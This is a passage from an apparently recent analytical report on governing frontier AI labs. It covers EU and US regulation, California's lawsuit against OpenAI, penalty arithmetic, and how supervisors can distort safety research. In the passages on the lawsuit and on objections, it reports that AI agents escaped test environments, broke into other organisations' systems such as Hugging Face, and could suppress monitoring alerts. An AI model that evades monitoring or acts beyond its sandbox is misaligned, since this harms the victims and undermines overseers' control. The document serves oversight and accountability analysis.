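Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office sent both companies more questions on 6 November, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. She said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Reporting deadlines cannot help with incidents a company has not noticed, and Virkkunen said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents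 were doing.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. A Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

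The Commission has a reasonable argument, because the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. But that phrase suggests a planned trial, and OpenAI did not plan to let its agents onto the internet. If the courts side with the companies, the Act could do little about models that a lab uses only in its own research, at least until something goes wrong outside the lab, and perhaps not even then. Europe would need to amend the law to give overseers a say before a lab uses a model internally.

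### Bills and laws still to check

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over harm. That would encourage companies to submit to checks, but it would also give them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them.

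Anyone writing a compliance plan should check the final text and status of both proposals before including them. The legislature's deadline to pass them was 31 August 2026, and the governor's deadline to act on them was a month later. Illinois's SB 315 needs the same check, particularly for any duty to hire an outside auditor.

Congress does not seem to have passed a general law on frontier AI safety by early December. Federal bills, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse unless they become law before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them. Their prospects may improve in the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). President Trump could still veto a bill.

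### Arrangements without legal force

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test frontier models. No law requires a lab to give them a model or to delay a launch because of their findings.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and the companies can choose an auditor that suits them.

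Promises like these can still create legal obligations indirectly. A company that advertises independent audits and then doesn't have them may be deceiving its customers, which consumer protection law forbids. Directors should therefore ask the company's lawyers to review public safety commitments as carefully as financial statements.

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Very little about its role is public. An unnamed American official said it brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe deployment of models, which suggests a coordinating body (UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*). It can presumably call meetings and ask agencies to use their existing powers, but it has no published authority to demand a lab's records, fine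 it or block a release. Congress would normally have to grant such powers.

The same official said the United States had not supported a French proposal for a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents because the administration feared unnecessary bureaucracy. For now, authorities in Brussels, California and Canberra can each question a lab about the same agents without seeing the answers it gave the others.

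### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a calculating company if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from the breach:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that a regulator discovers and proves the breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, a penalty of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion. The table compares that with a fixed cap of $1 million for a single violation. All the figures are illustrative.

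| Gain from the breach | Chance of detection needed with a $1 million cap | Chance of detection needed with a 3% penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | Over 50% | Over 0.04% |
| $20 million | No chance is high enough | Over 1.7% |
| $200 million | No chance is high enough | Over 16.7% |
| $2 billion | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

If the company could make $20 million by skipping two weeks of required testing, the fixed cap would not deter it, even if the regulator were certain to find out, unless the state could prove more than 20 separate violations. The percentage penalty would deter it even if the regulator caught only one such breach in 50. But neither penalty would stop a company that expected to gain $2 billion by reaching the market first, so an overseer also needs the power to hold back the release.

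Actual fines usually fall well below the maximum. If the company expected a fine of $120 million, a tenth of the 3% maximum, the chance of detection would have to exceed 16.7% to deter a violation that gained it $20 million. But lost customers and bad publicity can add to the cost of a small fine.

When a lab is fined, its shareholders usually pay, while its leader may keep a bonus for launching early. Some officials have therefore taken legal action against leaders personally. Florida has sued Sam Altman as well as OpenAI over alleged harms from ChatGPT, including to children, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A board can also penalise a leader without going to court, by making them repay bonuses after a serious breach.

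### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. It was the first state suit over the agents' attacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. His office had negotiated the terms of OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier.

Bonta brought two claims. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems. The second alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a whole community. He did not bring a separate claim under SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

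California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the Hugging Face attack as the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. OpenAI has admitted missing earlier warnings, which helps the state. But to prove deception, the state must also show that OpenAI's public statements were likely to mislead people.

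According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Without a description of each, neither the public nor the court can tell how many resembled the attack on Hugging Face.

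The dispute over the investigation centres on that list. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his inquiries by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. A company can legitimately contest a subpoena to protect legal advice or technical details that would help attackers. It could redact parts of an incident log for those reasons, but they hardly justify withholding the number, dates and severity of the incidents. If a company answers a subpoena with blog posts, the investigator could start by asking the court to order it to disclose those three facts.

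OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for disclosing misconduct by agents, and said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Other labs have had similar incidents, which may be a good reason to investigate them too, but does not show that OpenAI's testing was safe. OpenAI's reports are a better defence, since few companies publish so much about their own failures.

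The state wants the court to order safer practices and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and return money or property it obtained unfairly. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If the court counted 80 incidents once each against two defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it found that a false statement had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, they could reach $2.5 billion per defendant.

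The order to change practices could matter more than the money. For example, a judge could require OpenAI to monitor every agent run and punish it for contempt if it didn't. The company could not rewrite this review gate, but the judge would need technical help to design one that worked.

The nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against paint manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it did not want judges to regulate products through nuisance law. OpenAI could similarly argue that judges should not use nuisance law to regulate AI research.

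No court has ruled on the allegations. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November, and no later filing seems to have become public by early December. If the case goes to trial, it may reveal a lot about who knew what, as Musk's failed suit did about OpenAI's safety committee.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

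The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The agency has not accused any of the companies of breaking the law.

The FTC can compel documents and testimony, but it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It usually negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach. In 2019, Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken a 2012 order. The settlement also required an independent privacy committee on the board and regular certifications from Mark Zuckerberg. A similar order could give an AI company's directors duties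 that the leader could not remove, though it might come years after the conduct that prompted it.

### Objections to using the law

Critics argue that legislation can't keep up with AI. SB 53 supports their case because it tied the reporting of lost control to physical injury, and within a year agents were breaking into companies without hurting anyone. General laws stay applicable for longer. In 2025 Bonta told The San Francisco Standard that antitrust, consumer protection and criminal laws all applied to AI (*California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*, 2025). He left OpenAI to decide how to make ChatGPT safe. But general laws give a careful company little guidance in advance. Legislators can combine the two approaches by putting the basic duty in the statute and the technical details in a code that experts can revise.

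Regulators also have few specialists. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that the EU's AI Office had 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, 40 of them working on AI safety. The Commission has since appointed a panel of 60 independent experts, whose warnings can prompt an investigation. This will help, but the panel members have other jobs. An open letter to European leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the heaviest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks for the capacity to verify those declarations. In the meantime, a regulator can ask for a list of incidents and notice that one is missing without understanding a model as well as its developer does.

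Companies have a fair complaint about differing state rules. A single incident could require a report within 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California and five days in Europe, and each place defines an incident differently. Companies could solve part of the problem by meeting the shortest deadline everywhere, since reporting early to California breaks no law. One federal standard would be simpler. But a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which Bonta opposed and the Senate rejected in July 2025, would have removed the state rules without replacing them with a federal safety standard.

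The most difficult objection is that liability may discourage disclosure. Much of Bonta's case comes from OpenAI's own admissions. He cites the more than 80 incidents it reported to him, its October disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other labs may conclude it is safer not to look for such problems, or at least not to write them down.

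A lower penalty for companies that report themselves would help if the full penalty is high enough. Suppose the company in the earlier example has gained $20 million from a breach and has a 10% chance of being caught. If the full penalty is $1.2 billion, staying silent costs it an expected $120 million. A reduced penalty of $60 million would make reporting the breach cheaper than staying silent and still leave the breach unprofitable. If the penalty is capped at $1 million, staying silent costs an expected $100,000. The reduced penalty would have to be lower than that, so the company could confess and keep nearly all of the $20 million. The reduction should also have a deadline, and companies that come forward only after their victim has gone public should not get it.

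## Detecting a supervisor's influence on research

A lab that worries about liability can hold back research into how its AI agents misbehave without forbidding it. A supervisor, meaning anyone with authority over researchers' work, pay, computing resources or publications, can leave that research out of the plan, give it too few chips, or delay the paper until it no longer matters. None of this requires an order to reach a particular result, so the evidence is usually a pattern in ordinary records and rarely an incriminating email.

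| What the supervisor decides | How this can change the findings | Trace | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which questions to study | Nobody looks for an unwelcome answer | Proposals that managers rejected or dropped | The proposal was weak |
| Who gets computing and staff | A study is too small to settle anything | Requests compared with allocations | Every team is short |
| Whom to promote and reward | Researchers learn which findings help a career | Promotions and bonuses, sorted by topic | Some people do better work |
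| Which papers may appear | Bad news comes out late, softened or not at all | Drafts, reviewers' comments, waiting times | The paper contained errors or secrets |
| Who must prove their case | Doubt counts in favour of going ahead | The question that managers put to staff | Somebody has to decide before the evidence is complete |

### Choosing the questions

Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which summarises a WIRED article. Futurism's *Closed Book*, drawing on the same article, reports that at least two members of the team quit in frustration because OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing evidence that AI could harm the economy.

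Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a message to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but also build solutions, because it was putting the technology into the world. OpenAI told WIRED that the team's research covered possible disruption as well as benefits. Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, but an economist who read his message might still decide not to propose a study of job losses, and the study would then never exist, even though nobody had censored it.

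An overseer can look for such gaps by starting with an old research plan. In March 2022, for example, OpenAI published *A research agenda for assessing the economic impacts of code generation models*, which invited outside researchers to help study the effects of Codex, its early programming model. A director could list the agenda's questions and ask what became of each one and, if any were dropped, who dropped them and why.

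Companies can also influence the questions that outsiders study. In April 2026 OpenAI offered up to $100,000 in funding and up to $1 million in credits for its models to projects that advance its economic policy proposals. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, treats the whole policy document as marketing. That may be too harsh, since the money could pay for good work, but someone who expects the proposals to fail has little reason to apply. OpenAI has also opened a platform for "independent voices". One of its essays, *The future of the firm*, is by two OpenAI employees, Asirvatham and Mokski, with a note that the views are their own. The note is probably true, but readers also need to know who chooses the essays.

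In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count of what labs leave out. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities had published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for terms linked to high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers covered these areas, compared with 6% of the universities'. Six company papers dealt with behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery, and none examined addiction to AI systems.

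The gap between companies and universities is fairly small. At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 93 papers on these areas in just over five years, instead of 67. Companies also devoted a larger share of their research to safety and reliability overall (16%, against 12% at universities), though they concentrated on how models behave before release. The keyword search will have missed papers that used other terms, and the researchers did not collect papers from Meta's website. The biggest limitation is that they could count only published work, because an outsider can't tell whether a missing paper was never proposed or is finished and waiting for permission.

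### Allocating computing and staff

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than humans. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Less than a year later, it dissolved the team. Leike resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Goldman and Kahn (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

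*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely rejected the team's requests. The team of roughly 25 still published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

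OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work, especially by testing the models it was actually building. OpenAI had said in its original announcement that it expected "many teams" to contribute, so it could also argue that the 20% was never meant for one team alone.

The promise was also vague. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023. The team might have expected 20 units every year, 5 a year for four years, or 1 a year for three years and 17 in the fourth. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team which reading was right. On the last reading, 1% in the first year did not break the promise, but OpenAI dissolved the team long before the larger share was due. A promise like this should specify the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the dates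 and who will do the counting.

Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. That could suggest retaliation, or only that the team had lost its most influential advocate. Another source said the team had been short from the start, which would point to low priority or a general scarcity. An assessor could test these explanations by comparing how often managers refused each team's requests before and after that month. If managers refused 70% of the team's requests and 65% of everyone else's, the company was short of chips. If they refused only 20% of everyone else's, they had chosen to put other work first, and a director could ask them to defend that choice.

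Staff departures are hard to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was among those who left, and went to work on alignment at Anthropic. He wrote publicly that lack of support was not his reason for leaving and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in alignment research. An overseer who counted his departure as evidence of neglect would be ignoring his explanation.

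### Rewarding people

Researchers notice who gets promoted, and most can work out why. The clearest figures on this kind of pressure come from Boeing, where some employees certify aircraft designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration but are paid by Boeing.

Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, while it was seeking approval for the 737 MAX. Of the respondents, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A committee of the US House of Representatives published the results in its 2020 report on the aircraft, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The survey measured perceptions and did not establish that anybody had approved an unsafe part because of pressure. People who felt under pressure may also have been more likely to respond. Still, the 29% figure suggests that an overseer who relies on complaints could miss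 undue pressure, because staff may be afraid to report it.

In 2019 Boeing made its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of individual aircraft programmes. An AI lab could similarly stop product managers from setting the bonuses of the people who test their models. It could also ask Boeing's two questions every year, through an outside firm that keeps individual answers from managers.

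A leader can discourage rival ideas without meaning to. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while other researchers published about 8% more. The extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many came from people who had not worked in the field before.

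Few of the dead scientists could have blocked other people's grants or papers. Outsiders may have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a famous figure, or because the scientist's collaborators made the field unwelcoming. These results come from academic biology and may not apply to a company that can hire people with different ideas. But a head of research at an AI lab also controls pay and computing, so researchers there have more to lose by disagreeing. An assessor could privately ask junior researchers which idea they would test if the head of research left tomorrow. If several name the same idea and nobody has proposed it, the assessor has learned something that no document would show.

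### Reviewing papers before publication

In prepublication review, a company checks research before its authors may publish it. This is the easiest kind of influence to investigate because it usually leaves drafts and comments behind.

Google added a review of "sensitive topics" in 2020. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) quotes a senior manager who told the researchers behind a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone",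 but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. Google declined to comment on the story.

Three weeks earlier, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google wanted its employees to withdraw the paper or take their names off it. Gebru asked who had objected and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her.

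Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper left out relevant work, including research on making models more efficient. These would be good reasons to delay any paper, but some of Gebru's colleagues replied that reviewers normally looked for confidential material, not gaps in the literature, and often approved papers at short notice. Google could have settled this by publishing figures on how often it had enforced the two-week rule, because enforcing even a sensible rule only against unwelcome papers is a form of censorship.

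ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* reports that Google executives were introducing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and expected most papers to need no extra vetting. This should make reviews more predictable, but the papers most likely to embarrass the company would still be vetted.

By 2025 the main concern had shifted from reputation to competition. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the Financial Times. Fortune (2026) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* summarises researchers' claims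 to the Financial Times that DeepMind had also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

DeepMind replied that its changes preserved researchers' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it published work on security flaws after giving the affected companies time to fix them. That could explain some of the delay to papers about OpenAI, but not to papers about Google's own poor results. A six-month embargo also does more harm to a warning about a model's behaviour than to a new training method, because the method will still be useful afterwards but few people may still be using the model.

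Strauss and colleagues found that the number of papers DeepMind published fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that competition may be one cause, and that another may be DeepMind's change from a pure research lab into the home of Google's Gemini models. Researchers would likely publish less if they had moved to product work, so the fall doesn't prove that reviewers were blocking papers.

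The publication restrictions may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Zeki, a company that tracks the movement of AI researchers, found that 25% of those who left DeepMind over the past year went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers told Fortune that the restrictions may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. DeepMind did not respond to a request for comment. But rival labs were also offering a great deal of money, and they too keep some of their work secret.

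The Information reported in October 2025 that researchers at FAIR, Meta's long-established AI research group, faced an additional review before they could publish. It also reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had considered stepping down, partly because of such changes. Mark Zuckerberg had written in July that safety concerns would require Meta to be careful about what it released openly, though he was mainly discussing models rather than papers. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start a company, but he had several reasons for doing so.

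Miles Brundage has given a more balanced account of working under such rules. He advised OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI before becoming the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. When he left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but that they had become too much for him. He also wanted more independence and felt he had done much of what he set out to do there. OpenAI said it supported his decision, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding his team and moving its staff to other teams. Brundage did not claim that OpenAI had made him change a finding, so his departure is better evidence that the rules were burdensome than that they distorted results.

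### What sponsorship does to results

Medicine has much better measurements of commercial influence than AI does. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the Cochrane research network, combined evidence from 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%). They were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

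The sponsored studies looked no worse on the usual checks for bias, and were more likely to keep patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. An inspector who examined only their methods might therefore have found nothing wrong. Sponsors can get favourable results by comparing a drug with a weak alternative or publishing selectively, but they may also choose to test drugs that are more likely to work. The review can't separate these causes.

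Selective publication alone could produce an effect of this size. Suppose a lab runs 100 honest studies of its safeguards, and 60 have favourable results. If it publishes all 60 but only half of the other 40, then 75% of its published studies are favourable. That is 1.25 times the true share, although every published result is correct.

The 27% figure does not apply directly to AI labs. Their researchers are employees, so they may face more pressure than a university scientist with a company grant. But outsiders can repeat some tests on a released model in a few days, while repeating a drug trial can take years. Nobody has done a comparable study of AI research, partly because there is no reliable list of the studies labs have carried out.

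### Making the worried side prove danger

Supervisors can also influence a decision by choosing who has to prove their case. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F (12°C), the coldest at which the boosters had flown.

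NASA managers challenged the evidence that launching Challenger was unsafe. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster programme, asked whether Thiokol, the contractor, wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk privately. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Contractors normally had to prove that they were ready to fly, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe.

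Mulloy had some grounds for doubt. Hot gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F, and Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit the night before a launch. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent years studying the decision, concluded that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. NASA had gradually come to accept damaged seals as normal, and its managers routinely questioned engineers this way.

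A later analysis illustrates how much the burden of proof mattered. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used data from the 23 earlier flights to estimate the risk of a catastrophic O-ring failure. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, their figure for the temperature at launch, and about 2% at 60°F. A 13% risk is far too low for engineers to prove that a launch will fail, but far too high for managers to prove that it is safe, so the decision would have depended on which group had to make the case.

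AI labs can shift the burden of proof onto testers by fixing a launch date before testing is complete. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to sources cited by Fortune. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported later that year, in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, that some staff thought the company had released its o1 model too early. Neither complaint proves that a model was unsafe. But when the date is already fixed, testers have to find a reason to delay before time runs out, and nobody has to show that the testing period is long enough.

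An assessor should look for the exact question managers asked. Asking "Does anyone have a blocking objection?" puts the burden on the person who is worried, rather than on the person who wants to launch, as "What evidence do we have that this is safe?" would. It also helps if reviewers can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "can't tell", and if the assessor then checks what the lab did each time a reviewer answered "can't tell".

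### When direction from above helps research

Supervisors have to make most of these choices, and good choices improve research. DeepMind's leaders concentrated people and computing on predicting the shapes of proteins. This produced AlphaFold2, which over 2 million researchers in 190 countries have used, according to Sherwood News. Without that direction, the same scientists might have produced many smaller papers on unrelated subjects.

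Managers also have to stop work that is going badly. Researchers tend to overrate their own projects, and a lab that gave every team all the computing power it asked for would soon run out. Altman and Brockman may sincerely have believed that testing current models would reduce more risk than preparing for machines that did not yet exist. Many safety researchers disagree, but choosing between two kinds of safety research is part of running a lab.

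Supervisors can have good reasons to intervene in a paper, such as keeping the lab's secrets or correcting real mistakes. These reasons are most convincing when supervisors apply them regardless of the result. If a lab withholds a jailbreak because it would help attackers, it should also withhold equally dangerous details from a paper that praises its safeguards. Supervisors are probably distorting research if their standards become stricter whenever the results are unfavourable to the lab.

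### Telling management from distortion

The most useful check is to compare the studies a lab planned with those it published. Turner and colleagues (2008) did this for 12 antidepressants, using records that drug companies had to file with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' view, made them look positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The researchers could not tell whether companies, authors or journals were responsible, but they could measure the distortion because they had a complete list of trials.

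An AI lab can create such a list by recording every substantial study before it begins. Suppose that after two years the list contains these completed studies:

| Result for the company | Completed | Published within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| Unfavourable | 20 | 6 (30%) |

If the result had made no difference to publication, about 12 of the 20 unfavourable studies should have appeared, and the chance of six or fewer appearing would be about 1 in 1,000. The unfavourable studies might still have been weaker, so the next step is to have an outsider grade the methods of all 60 studies with the results hidden. If the grades are similar, the lab's managers should explain why so few of the unfavourable studies were published.

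The other checks need records that most labs already keep:

- Compare the first and last drafts of a sample of papers. Corrections to methods are normal, but an assessor should ask about a warning that disappeared from the abstract while the data stayed the same.
- Compare how long favourable and unfavourable papers waited for approval, and how many departments had to agree.
- Compare the computing that each team asked for with what it received, on which hardware and how soon.
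- Ask for the written reason behind each rejected proposal or paper, then look for cases where the same reason applied and managers said yes.
- If managers cite secrecy, ask whether a version without the secret details could appear, and on what date the restriction will end.
- Check whether managers stopped a study before or after they saw its early results. Stopping it afterwards is more suspicious, unless the plan had specified in advance when to stop.

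A lab can also reduce the temptation by deciding whether to publish a study before anyone knows the result. Some journals already do this and call the resulting papers registered reports. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Part of the difference may be because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas. At an AI lab, reviewers would still need to remove dangerous details before publication, but they could no longer reject a paper because they disliked the result.

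Small labs will have too few studies for statistics to help much. A director there can ask the head of research to name the last study that embarrassed the company, then ask the researchers who wrote it how they got the computing power and what they had to change before it was published.

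## Recognising the effects of political and reputational pressure

Supervisors often restrict research because they fear a reaction from, for example, a senator, a newspaper, a large customer or their own staff. This pressure can improve research as well as damage it, so an overseer should find out how the work changed before objecting.

### How outside pressure reaches researchers

Leaders anticipate criticism and may drop a risky project before anyone complains. After a scandal, they tend to give lawyers and communications staff more say over research, as Google did with its review of "sensitive topics". These staff are good at spotting a sentence that could embarrass the company, but they usually can't judge whether it is true.

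Customers can threaten to cancel contracts, and recruits can choose another employer. In 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. CNBC reported the following year that the share of graduates from top universities who accepted Facebook's job offers had fallen from about 85% to between 35% and 55%. Facebook disputed the figures, but a head of research who believed them would have had a strong reason to avoid another controversy, even without pressure from politicians.

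### Careful work, avoidance and show

Suppose a newspaper attacks a lab over a study that found the lab's chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in poor English. The researchers might repeat the study with more questions and ask doctors to grade the answers, or they might stop studying medical advice. The lab might instead announce a fairness programme with no budget and no influence over the next release.

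| Result | What changes | What an assessor would find |
|---|---|---|
| More careful work | Methods and safeguards | Repeat tests, corrected errors, conclusions that sometimes go against the critics |
| Avoidance | The choice of topics | Proposals that stop arriving, staff who move to safer subjects |
| Work done for show | Publicity and wording | An announcement with no deadline or budget, old projects under blander titles |

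A single scandal can produce all three, sometimes in the same team.

### What the experiments found

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify one's views or actions to someone else. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments on it and found that accountability could reduce bias, make no difference or make bias worse. People thought most self-critically when they knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. It also helped if the audience cared about accuracy, wanted to hear how people had reached their judgment, and had a legitimate reason to ask.

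Philip Tetlock's explanation, as summarised in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, assumes that people generally want the approval of those they answer to. If they know what those people think, agreeing is the easiest way to win approval. If they don't, they have to prepare for objections from several directions.

Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger tested this in an experiment published in 1989. They asked students for their views on controversial political issues. Some students expected their answers to remain confidential, while others expected to justify them to a liberal, a conservative, or somebody whose politics they didn't know. The researchers also varied whether students wrote down their thoughts before or after stating a position. Coders then graded the written thoughts for complexity, meaning how far the students recognised that an issue had several sides and worked out how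 those sides were related.

Students who knew the audience's politics shifted their stated views towards them. Those who did not know the audience's politics, and wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, produced the most complex reasoning. But accountable students who had already stated a position spent most of their effort defending it.

The participants were students talking to strangers about politics, with no salary or product launch at stake. Complex reasoning also isn't always accurate. In a separate experiment, Tetlock and Boettger found that people who had to justify their predictions of students' grades gave more weight to irrelevant details.

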